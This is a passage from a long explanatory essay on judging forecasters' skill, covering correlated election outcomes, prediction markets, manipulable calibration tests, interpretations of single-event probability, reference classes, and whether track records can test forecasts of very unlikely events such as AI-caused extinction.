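With m independent outcomes it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

**Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

If the correlation were, for illustration, 0.5, then 50 states would count as 50/25.5, or about two, independent outcomes. If it were 0.1, they would count as about eight. Adding more places can't raise the effective sample size above 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even 3,000 counties would count as only two outcomes. Grimmer and colleagues expect counties to be even more strongly correlated than states.

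Forecasts from many election years are therefore better evidence of skill than many forecasts from one year. According to the Harvard Gazette's *researchers come up with a better way to forecast election results* (2023), Gary King and his colleagues tested a model on more than 10,000 congressional races over more than six decades. If errors in the same year had a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 races spread evenly over 30 elections would provide as much information as about 290 independent races. That is still a much larger record than any presidential forecaster has. But Grimmer and colleagues warn that models that do well in areas such as congressional races or sport won't necessarily do well in presidential elections.

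They also ran a more realistic simulation. They assumed FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right, simulated up to 1,000 elections from it, and counted how many it took to distinguish that model from four other forecasts. The simulation included the correlations between states.

| Forecast compared with the true model | Elections needed: state Brier score | Elections needed: share of states called correctly | Elections needed: error in electoral votes |
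|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 27 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | More than 1,000 |
| PredictIt (a betting market) | 22 | 23 | 44 |

The state Brier score gives the shortest waits, but even those run from 56 to 88 years. Most people care more about who wins the presidency, and because a few swing states decide that, a forecaster can do better across the states on average but worse at predicting the president. The real waits would probably be longer, because the simulation kept voters, polls and models fixed, while all three change between elections.

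### What the margins add

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who works on The Economist's election model, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* He agreed that there are too few elections but thought the claim that scientists are "decades to millennia away" was overstated.

Gelman's main objection is that counting only wins and losses ignores most of the evidence. When Ronald Reagan won the 1984 election by 18 points, a forecaster who had predicted a landslide and a pundit who had picked him by flipping a coin would each get credit for one correct call. Gelman notes that models using "fundamentals", such as economic growth and whether a president is running again, correctly predicted the winners from 1984 to 1996, and that none of those elections was a toss-up. Most elections since 2000 have been close, which makes coin-flippers look better than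 they usually would.

Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight makes a similar point about states. A monkey doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican, and one mistake like that would cancel whatever it gained by saying 50% in the swing states. He suggests a tougher benchmark, a pundit who expects each state to vote the way it did last time.

Gelman also argues that results can quickly rule out bad forecasts. In 2016, some forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning, while FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about 30%. Trump's victory was about 30 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast, so that one election was strong evidence against the 99% forecasts.

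Researchers can catch some bad models before election day. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) explains that a good forecast shouldn't regularly swing from 90% to 10%. If a model is calibrated throughout the campaign, candidates it puts at 90% lose 10% of the time, and those whose chances later fall to 10% lose 90% of the time. So at most about 11% (0.1/0.9) of the candidates it puts at 90% can later fall to 10%, since otherwise more than 10% of them would lose.

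Grimmer and colleagues answered that forecasts from decades ago look reasonable in retrospect but still need to be distinguished from other plausible ones. By their figures, a forecaster who started in 1980 and called 85% of winners correctly would take until 2028 to reliably beat the coin-flipper. Beating a pundit who calls the obvious elections correctly would take even longer. Gelman replied that they were still counting correctly called winners, and that the point of a good model is to predict the margin.

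He is right, at least about coin-flippers. A forecaster who usually gets within two or three points of the vote is better than someone who says 50% before a landslide. But margins don't make it much easier to rank serious forecasters. Grimmer and colleagues compared predictions of the two main parties' vote shares from 2008 to 2020. Fundamentals models missed by 1.0 percentage point on average and poll-based models by 0.9. Poll-based models were closer in 2008 and 2012, and fundamentals models were closer in 2016 and 2020. Their simulation of electoral votes also didn't reduce forecasts to wins and losses, yet it gave some of the longest waits before forecasters could be told apart.

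Both sides accept that results alone can't rank reasonable forecasts. Gelman writes in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, published in *Nature* just before the 2024 election, that it could take "hundreds of years" of elections to distinguish them. In 2016 the New York Times gave Trump a 15% chance of winning, and FiveThirtyEight gave him 30%. His victory favored FiveThirtyEight's forecast over the Times's by only a factor of two.

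They still disagree about what follows from this. Grimmer and colleagues think that if nobody can check the probabilities, nobody can know whether they mean anything or whether their ups and downs are more real than a television pundit's musings. Gelman thinks this is slightly overstated. He argues that people will combine polls and economic data somehow, so it makes sense to do it well.

### One more result

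The Postrider's *How Did the 2024 Postrider Election Model Hold Up?* lists Harris's final chances of winning the 2024 election as 50% at FiveThirtyEight, 53% at Split Ticket and 56% at The Economist. After Trump won, their Brier scores for the national result were 0.25, 0.28 and 0.31. This ranking is very weak evidence of skill, because it would have been reversed if Harris had won.

Prediction markets gave Trump better odds than poll-based models did. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares these models with markets such as Kalshi, an exchange where a contract pays $1 if a given candidate wins, so its price can serve as a probability. Crane and Strumpf scored each forecast daily for about a month before the election, with lower scores being better. On the national race, four markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the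 three models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Crane and Strumpf, who got their trading data from Kalshi, conclude that Kalshi beat the leading forecasters "decisively".

That is too strong for a comparison that rests mostly on one night's results. The month of daily scores all depend on the same outcome, so the effective sample size for the national race is one. The markets' scores correspond to giving Trump about a 58% chance, and his victory was only about 1.2 times as likely under that forecast as under a 50% forecast. Kalshi also did better in the seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so any forecaster who gave him a slightly higher chance would have scored better in every one. FiveThirtyEight did better in 24 House races, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241, though Kalshi had opened its markets for those races only six days before the election.

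The same paper mentions a longer record, in which New York betting markets picked the winner of nearly every presidential election between 1884 and 1940. Very few misses in fifteen elections are hard to attribute to luck, but this is evidence about New York betting a century ago, and the markets had no scientific polls to compete with for most of that period.

### The best of a thousand guessers

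With enough forecasters, somebody will have an impressive record even if nobody has any skill. Suppose 1,000 people answer 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. On average they get 50 right, but the best of them will probably get about 66. Any particular coin-flipper has slightly less than a one in a thousand chance of doing that well, so we should expect about one such score among 1,000 people. The score looks like strong evidence of skill only if we ignore the other 999. On the next 100 questions, that person will probably get about 50 right.

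Something similar happens after every election. *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a dozen articles with presidential forecasts in 2024, according to its *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*. The political scientist Brad Lockerbie predicted that Harris would get 49.1% of the two-party vote, and she got 49.19%. East Carolina University announced that he had "nailed it again" in *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. A different model predicted the exact electoral vote, 312 to 226, according to *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts*. The data archive ICPSR called that model "proven" in *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race*. Supporters of either forecast could call it the most accurate by choosing what to measure.

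A forecast this close isn't very surprising when there are so many attempts. Suppose twelve independent models each typically miss the vote share by about two points (a standard deviation of two, with no bias). Each then has about a 4% chance of landing within a tenth of a point of the result, but the chance that at least one does is 39%. Both winners may well be good models. To find out, we'd need to score their forecasts for every later election.

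Crowds usually contain a mixture of skill and luck, so the leaders should fall back only part of the way. On average, the share of a leader's advantage that survives on new questions is

**Surviving share = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)**

On 100 yes-or-no questions, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points in either direction. If people's true accuracy also varies by about five points, half of a leader's advantage will survive. With 400 questions, luck moves scores by only about 2.5 points, so 80% will survive. (These figures assume that the questions are independent. Correlated questions leave more room for luck.)

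The superforecasters stayed highly accurate on new questions year after year, so luck can't be the main explanation for their scores. But this doesn't show how much of their lead came from individual ability. The Good Judgment Project put them in groups with each other after selecting them, and working with other excellent forecasters may have helped.

### Passing without knowing anything

So far we've assumed that forecasters say what they believe. Forecasters who only want a good record can sometimes get one by giving forecasts they don't believe, especially if they are judged on calibration.

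Forecasters who choose their own questions can easily make themselves look well calibrated. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance to each of ten events, and only six happened. They can then give 80% to each of ten more events that are certain to happen, which brings the total to 16 out of 20, or exactly 80%.

Forecasters who can't choose their questions can still be calibrated by always stating the base rate. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated there, and so is one who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one.

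The 50% forecaster at least has to know that half of the days are wet. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost certain of being well calibrated in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random, whatever the weather does.

Randomness is necessary because an adversary who controlled the weather and could predict the forecasts could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast below 50% would then be too low, and every other forecast too high. If the forecaster makes a random choice at the last moment, the adversary has to set the weather without knowing the forecast.

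In a simple version of the trick, from later proofs, the forecaster uses only the probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and tallies how often it has rained after each. If one of them has matched the frequency of rain so far, or hasn't been used yet, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, 0% must have been too low and 100% too high, so somewhere between them are two neighbours, say 40% and 50%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

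The forecaster picks 40% or 50% at random, giving more weight to the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain would increase the accumulated error for 40% and reduce it for 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right weights, these effects cancel on average, apart from a small error due to the gap between 40% and 50%. So the errors can't build up, whatever the weather, and spacing the possible forecasts more closely makes the remaining error smaller.

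Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a very broad class of tests, including ones more sophisticated than calibration, cannot reliably expose an ignorant forecaster. *Calibration*, a 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra, explains his result. Suppose a test is scored after a fixed number of forecasts, using only the forecasts and the outcomes, and that anyone who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows only how the test works can choose forecasts at random in a way that also gives at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes.

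A test that lasts only one day shows why. If the true chance of rain is 50%, an informed forecaster says 50%, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. A tester who wants to fail informed forecasters only rarely must therefore pass a 50% forecast whether it rains or not, so an ignorant forecaster can say 50% and be sure to pass. Over 100 days, saying 50% every time may no longer work, because the tester can fail that forecaster if it rains every day. But the tester must still pass informed forecasters almost all the time, whatever the true chances of rain are. Sandroni used a theorem from game theory to show that an ignorant forecaster can then pass, whatever the weather, by choosing forecasts at random in the right proportions.

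According to Foster and Vohra's survey, keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. Setting a pass mark on a proper scoring rule doesn't help either, because the tester would need to know what score an informed forecaster could achieve, and that depends on how predictable the events are.

These theorems show what is possible, not what forecasters actually do, and some tests can get around them. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which computer scientists think ordinary computers cannot do efficiently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, require the forecaster to give a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts it would make after events that never happen. No random strategy can be relied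 on to pass their test on every sequence of outcomes, but in its basic form the test needs an infinitely long record. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that testers with prior beliefs about the probabilities can usually tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones.

### Comparing rivals

Testing forecasters against each other is the most practical way around the problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, with any desired reliability, after some fixed number of forecasts. The test compares the probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) adds the qualification that if the test fails to identify the informed forecaster, the other one's forecasts must have been close to the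 informed ones.

In 2008 Feinberg and Stewart proposed another comparative test, called cross-calibration, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the rivals gave a particular forecast. In the place where it rains every other day, the forecaster who says 50% every day clearly fails this test, while the rival passes. It always rains on the days when the rival says 100%, so a forecast of 50% on those days is badly wrong.

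Ignorant forecasters can no longer prepare for the test, because it now depends on what a better-informed rival will say, which they don't know. If they knew the rival's method, they could prepare as before.

Comparative tests still need enough outcomes. The forecaster from the first section says 80% on days when it rains 80% of the time and 20% on days when it rains 20% of the time. After 24 days, the actual weather will typically be about 100 times as likely under that forecaster's probabilities as under a constant forecast of 50%. Reaching the same ratio between the election forecasters who say 89% and 85% would typically take about 680 elections.

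Comparing forecasters also works only if at least one of them knows something. Foster and Vohra's survey describes another result, by Olszewski and Sandroni, about tests meant to select a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If none of the forecasters knows them, each can still produce false forecasts that pass the test, without coordinating and however events turn out.

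## Can a probability for an event that happens only once be right or wrong?

The tests in the previous section are meant to identify a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The idea of a true probability makes fairly good sense for rain, because similar days recur. It is harder to apply to whether Greece would leave the euro, which many people asked in 2015. No country had ever left, and Greece didn't leave either. If somebody had put the chance at 20%, nobody could check that number by rerunning 2015 a hundred times and counting the exits.

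Statisticians and philosophers have disagreed for about a century over what the probability of a one-time event means. Each interpretation implies a different account of how a forecaster could get that probability wrong.

### What the number might mean

The mathematician Richard von Mises thought a probability for a single event had no meaning in the theory of probability. In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he said that probability describes long series of repeated observations, such as throws of a die. The probability of a six in such a series is the fixed value that the share of sixes approaches as the throws continue, provided that no betting system based on earlier throws can pick out a subset with a different share. In his view, a probability of surviving to 41 likewise applies to a large group of healthy 40-year-old men, but not to any one man in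 the group. He called a probability of death for "Mr. X" "utter nonsense" (quoted in Yap 2022).

For the same reason, he refused to give a probability that Napoleon was a real person and not a solar myth. He didn't object to people calling such things probable in conversation, just as physicists can accept loose talk about energy. But on his view, the 20% for Greece was neither right nor wrong, because it wasn't a probability in the mathematical sense.

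Broad (1937) noticed that von Mises was mixing two arguments. The first is that his definition of probability applies only to series, so it can't give an individual Mr. Smith a chance of survival. The second is that Mr. Smith belongs to the groups of English men, English people and Europeans, which all have different survival rates. The second problem remains even for people who reject von Mises's definition.

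In the 1950s, Karl Popper objected to the definition with a puzzle about dice. Somebody throws a loaded die thousands of times, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in, and about 1/4 of all the throws are sixes. Yet the chance of a six on each fair throw is surely 1/6. Von Mises could reply that the fair throws belong to a different series, made up of throws of fair dice. Popper answered that the die and the way of throwing it define that series, so the probability must belong to them. He called this kind of probability a propensity, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce certain results.

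In Popper's view, a set-up can have a propensity even if nobody repeats it, so a single forecast can be wrong. If the state of Greece's banks, politics and debt talks in early 2015 gave exit a propensity of 5%, then a forecast of 20% was too high. But the only way to measure a propensity directly is to repeat the set-up, which nobody could do for Greece.

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s treated probabilities as degrees of belief, which people reveal by the bets they accept. Someone who will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth €1 if Greece leaves gives its exit a probability of 20%. On this view, the clearest error is inconsistency. If a forecaster gives 60% to Greece leaving and 60% to its staying, a bookmaker can sell the forecaster a ticket on each for 60 cents. The forecaster pays €1.20, gets €1 back, and loses 20 cents whatever Greece does.

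Very different forecasts can avoid such losses. A forecaster who says 1% for leaving and 99% for staying is consistent, and so is one who says 99% for leaving and 1% for staying. De Finetti, who wrote that "probability does not exist" outside people's minds, accepted this. When Greece stayed, the forecaster who said 99% for leaving would have lost money and received a terrible Brier score, but de Finetti wouldn't have called the earlier belief mistaken.

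Ramsey thought we could also judge the habits that produce beliefs. His example was the habit of seeing a yellow toadstool and concluding that it is unwholesome. The best degree of belief for someone with this habit is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. We would have to check many yellow toadstools to tell whether the person's belief was too strong.

### How little one outcome shows

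Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the first gave the actual outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the first forecast by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. A listener who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should raise their confidence in the 1% forecast only from 50% to about 52%.

If the event happens, it favours the forecaster who said 10% over the one who said 1% by 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1. A listener who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be correct should become 91% confident in the 10% forecast. But even if 10% is correct, there is a 90% chance that the event won't happen, and that outcome would slightly favour the 1% forecast. It would take about 24 independent questions with the same pair of forecasts, and no event on any of them, to favour the 1% forecaster as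 strongly as a single event favours the other.

Human extinction would be strong evidence for a 10% forecast over a 1% forecast, but nobody would be left to use it. People could only score survival to the deadline, which would favour the 1% forecast by 1.1 to 1.

A single outcome can completely refute a forecast only if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of zero. An outcome given a very low probability is still strong evidence against the forecast, as Trump's victory in 2016 was against the people who had given Clinton a 99% chance of winning. For most single forecasts, a bad result could just as well be bad luck.

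### Pooling questions that never repeat

Ramsey's basket of toadstools suggests a way round this problem. Forecasters in the IARPA tournaments gave probabilities for events that could happen only once, such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a particular date. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 such events, anyone can count how many happened. The events form a series with a frequency, even if they have nothing in common except that the same person gave them the same probability.

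Many people who work on foreign policy doubt that numerical probabilities mean much. Mark Lowenthal, in a textbook on intelligence, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from conveying greater conviction. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that "we simply do not know" about some uncertain matters, because there is no scientific basis for calculating their probability.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether the exact numbers in probability forecasts are arbitrary. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 members of the Good Judgment Project had made on 380 questions, rounded each to the midpoint of a broader category, and compared the Brier scores before and after. If the exact numbers had been arbitrary, rounding would not have worsened the scores, and might even have improved them by pulling overconfident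 forecasts towards the middle.

The categories imitated the language of US intelligence reports. A phrase such as "we assess" means little more than "probably true", so it divides forecasts into two categories. Confidence levels of "low", "moderate" and "high" give three categories, and the official 2015 scale has seven, from "remote" to "almost certain".

| Forecasters | Median Brier score before rounding | Increase with seven categories | With three | With two |
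|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.121 | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.100 | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

These increases are medians across questions. The averages are larger, reaching 562% for superforecasters with two categories, but percentages are misleading when the original score is almost zero. Changing a forecast from 1% to 25% for an event that doesn't happen multiplies its Brier score by 625.

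Rounding made every group less accurate, so the numbers must have contained some information that the categories lost. The official seven-term scale preserved most of it. An analyst who uses those terms carefully loses about 1% in accuracy, while one who writes only "we assess" loses a great deal. Better forecasters lost more accuracy, as one would expect if they were drawing finer distinctions. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 categories of probability.

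The results were mixed for very low and very high probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts below about 15% to the middle of that range, superforecasters again became less accurate. For forecasters as a whole, the average Brier score got worse, but the median got slightly better and the logarithmic score improved. Both 1% and 10% fall within that range, so the study gives much less reason to trust an ordinary forecaster's choice between them than a choice between 40% and 60%.

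The forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average. The researchers got similar results for shorter and longer horizons, but had no forecasts that looked several years ahead. Within the horizons they covered, their results are a good answer to the claim that nobody can attach meaningful numbers to political events that happen only once.

### What pooling assumes

Counting someone's 70% forecasts together assumes that they belong in the same group. De Finetti made this assumption precise and called it exchangeability. Outcomes are exchangeable for someone who thinks that their order and identity don't matter. For three coin tosses, such a person gives heads-heads-tails the same probability as heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads.

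De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an unlimited series of outcomes exchangeable must treat them as if they came from a coin with an unknown bias. Past outcomes are then evidence about the bias, and the bias determines what to expect next. Suppose that 70 of the 100 events to which a forecaster gave 70% have happened, and a listener began by thinking every possible frequency equally likely. The listener's probability for the next such event should be

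(70 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 70%.

So someone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief can still learn from frequencies and apply what they learn to a single new case. But exchangeability is itself a judgement, and the theorem gives no rule for when to make it.

A forecaster's record on one kind of event, such as elections in Russia, can bear on a very different kind, such as nuclear tests in North Korea, but only if her 70% deserves similar trust in both cases. That depends on how she arrived at it. If she succeeds by finding out how often similar things have happened and then adjusting promptly to the news, her record bears on a new question only when similar things have happened before and useful news is likely to arrive.

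With enough outcomes, researchers can check part of this by splitting the record. Friedman and colleagues sorted their questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, and found that neither region nor topic strongly predicted how finely forecasters could distinguish between probabilities. That supports pooling short-range political questions. Researchers can't run the same check on a kind of question that has never had an outcome.

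### Which past cases count?

A forecaster who wants a base rate has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats a philosopher's example about a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid. Ten of the attendees are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 33% with the Canadians and 10% with the scouts.

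(With these exact figures, Alfred must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so somebody who is both a scout and a Canadian must be among them. If 20 people had paid, the three classes would still disagree and arithmetic wouldn't settle it.)

The people in a narrower class are more like Alfred, but there are fewer of them, and a class of people exactly like him would contain only Alfred. Broad separated this problem from von Mises's definition. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every informative theory of probability. A propensity theorist, for example, must decide which features define the set-up. *The propensity theory* (2007) accepts that this is a difficulty and looks for a solution in the causes of the event.

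People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of numbers. But Hájek objects that a theory this permissive doesn't explain why anyone should be guided by the numbers. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that switching from propensities to degrees of belief doesn't help, because we still have to decide which facts about the world should shape our beliefs. Hájek suggests that all probabilities are conditional. Alfred has one probability given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian, but no unconditional probability. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one we should act on.

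The problem becomes much less serious when there are many cases. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and for a group of 1,000 patients one gives an average chance of 30% and the other 10%. The share who actually return will differ from at least one model's average by ten percentage points or more. Researchers can correct that model and look for the next group on which the two disagree. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this makes the models more accurate until they rarely differ by much. They estimate that around 34,000 cases would be enough to bring two fairly good models within five points of each other for 95% of patients.

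The proof assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population, and it doesn't establish the right probability for any one patient. If an event is the only member of its population, there are no other cases to use to correct the models.

### An election, a currency and the end of humanity

Election forecasters are in a position fairly close to the hospital's. Past elections show how far polls usually miss, and a forecaster who averages the polls and allows for errors of that size can use the same method next time. There are too few presidential elections to rank good forecasters, and polling changes, but it's reasonable to think that what worked in the last few elections will help in the next one.

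Philip Tetlock argues that events often seem unprecedented only because the observer has chosen a very narrow class to compare them with. For a Greek exit from the euro, he suggests several broader classes, including failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Each resembles part of how Greece might have left. Its talks with creditors, for example, could have failed as other talks have. The classes give different base rates, so a forecaster has to weigh them. Tetlock makes the same argument about the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

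A forecaster with a good record on negotiations and treaties therefore had relevant experience, even though nobody had experience of countries leaving the euro. The tournament questions also covered many events that would have looked just as unique to a specialist, and forecasters still did well on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept much of this defence for geopolitics but reject it for human extinction caused by AI. They consider three proposed reference classes: extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. They object that none of these can show whether anyone can build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) or whether humans would lose control of it. Those are the main things forecasters are uncertain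 about.

This is a strong objection to the three classes. Tetlock's classes for Greece contain events that came about in a similar way, while the classes for AI mostly contain events with similar results: a species dies out, society changes enormously, or many people die. The number of species that have gone extinct is almost no evidence about whether people can control a machine.

Other reference classes look closer, but they support opposite conclusions. Humans have wiped out many less capable species, which suggests a high risk from something more capable than humans. Past warnings that a technology would end the world have all been wrong, which suggests a low risk. But the second class can contain only false alarms, since nobody would be around to record a correct warning. The species in the first class did not design humans, so they had no chance to make humans safer.

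Forecasters can also break the question into steps, some of which have better precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that skill at predicting AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. But a well-supported estimate for one step doesn't make up for ignorance about another. Suppose forecasters agreed on a 60% chance of superintelligent AI by some date, but their estimates of the chance that it would then cause extinction ranged from 0.1% to 50%. The overall probability would range from 0.06% to 30% because they disagreed about the second step, which has no precedents.

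None of this shows that the risk is small. A lack of suitable past cases undermines a confident forecast of 0.01% as much as a confident forecast of 30%.

### Degrees of uniqueness

Narayanan and Kapoor call extinction from AI "an event like no other", but say the difference is "a matter of degree, not kind". They put coin tosses at one end of a spectrum, where the past is a very reliable guide. Car accidents come next, then geopolitical events, and extinction from AI is much further along. No event is exactly like any other, so a forecaster has to judge how much a given difference matters to the forecast.

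An event is less unique in this sense when past cases came about in a similar way, when different reasonable reference classes give similar rates, and when the forecaster has succeeded on comparable questions over a comparable period. A well-tested theory can also help when there are no direct precedents. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones. They understand how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting today's AI failures to the loss of control over a superintelligent system.

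An event is closer to unique when the conditions that produced earlier cases have changed, or when its outcome depends mostly on a step that has never occurred. Long deadlines make this more likely because they leave more time for conditions to change.

A listener can allow for all this by asking how likely it is that the new question belongs with the old ones. Call that probability w. Then

**Listener's probability = w × (how often such forecasts came true) + (1 − w) × (what the listener would believe without the record)**

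Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, and events she gave 10% in the past have happened 10% of the time. The listener, who would otherwise have said 40%, takes a weighted average of the two estimates. If the weight on the forecaster's estimate is 0.9 for an election, 0.6 for Greece and 0.05 for extinction from AI (illustrative values), the listener should end up at 13%, 22% and 38.5% respectively. The forecaster's record is equally good in all three cases, but it hardly changes the listener's estimate for extinction from AI.

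Narayanan and Kapoor consider an extreme case in which a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They wouldn't change their minds at all, which amounts to setting w to zero. They might change their minds if she explained her reasons, but then they would be relying on her explanation and not on her record.

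## Can a record on ordinary events test forecasts of very unlikely ones?

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. They disagree by a factor of 10,000, but both expect no disaster, and usually none happens. Even with hundreds of similar cases, it would be hard to tell which forecaster was right, because nearly every outcome would be the same.

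### The rule of three

If an event has a 1% chance of happening in each of 300 independent trials, the chance that it never happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone who has watched 300 trials without an occurrence can therefore rule out a risk of 1% or more at the 95% level, meaning that such a clean record would be at most 5% likely if the risk were that high. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

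**Highest risk still open after n trials with no occurrence ≈ 3/n**

The 3 arises because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−np) falls to 5% when np is about 3.

Ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about three million trials. The IARPA tournaments had at most 150 questions a year. At that rate, reaching three million would take 20,000 years, even if every question were about a one-in-a-million event. It would take longer if the trials were correlated.

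### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that track records can't expose forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They imagine a forecaster, F, who states the true probability of every event, and another, G, who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. F and G forecast different sets of events, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better average logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for the same chance with the Brier score.

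A footnote gives their reasoning. G's floor matters only for the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and even there it costs G very little. The difference in average scores is therefore tiny compared with the luck in them. The footnote leaves out the constants, though, which makes the first figure too low. The fuller calculation uses

**Forecasts needed = 1.645² × V / D²**

Here D is F's average advantage per forecast, V is the variance of the gap between one of F's scores and one of G's, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance of being ahead. On the logarithmic score, D is about 0.000025 and V is 0.5, so each forecaster needs about 2 billion forecasts. On the Brier score, D is about 0.00000033 and V is about 0.078, so each needs about 2 trillion.

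Almost all of this luck comes from events on which F and G would give the same forecast. In a tournament, where rivals answer the same questions, F and G would get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1%, so the luck on those events would cancel. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, but their formula still applies, and it shows V on the logarithmic score dropping from 0.5 to about 0.000025.

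| | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 2 billion | 108,000 | 1,080 |
| Brier score | 2 trillion | 81,000 | 810 |

(The formula treats luck as following a bell curve, which is rough here because only about five of the 1,080 unlikely events would happen. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score raises 1,080 to about 1,400, and 108,000 to about 140,000.)

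A tournament designed to detect G's overestimation could do so with about a thousand well-chosen questions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

They are still right about the records that forecasters have. At 150 questions a year, 1,400 questions would take more than nine years, even if the organisers asked only about very unlikely events. Beating G also wouldn't show that F can forecast much smaller risks well. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a chance below 1 in 10,000, so F could beat G while forecasting those events badly.

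A forecaster who says 1% when every true probability is one in a million is easier to expose. If none of 300 such events happens, that result is about 20 times as likely under a forecast of one in a million as under a forecast of 1%. But it is 97% as likely under a forecast of 1 in 10,000 as under one in a million, so the record would show that 1% was too high but not what the right number was.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring encourages forecasters to exaggerate. They argue that because the logarithmic score has an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens, a forecaster who is unsure should choose the higher end of the plausible range. But a forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% will get the best expected score, on either rule, by saying about 0.5%. Although that is near the top of the range, it isn't really an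 exaggeration, because it is the average of the two chances and therefore the probability this forecaster should give the event.

### What ordinary scores leave out

Most tournaments mix likely and unlikely events, and good forecasts of the unlikely ones barely affect the average Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, and scores about 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, and scores about 0.1, which is better. (The logarithmic score is kinder to the first forecaster. If the second is calibrated and always says about 82% or 18% on the coin flips, the two finish almost level, at −0.35 and −0.34.)

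Betting provides more direct evidence about small probabilities. Bettors tend to pay too much for longshots, so unlikely outcomes happen less often than their prices imply. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes it as "a central empirical regularity" of betting and prediction markets.

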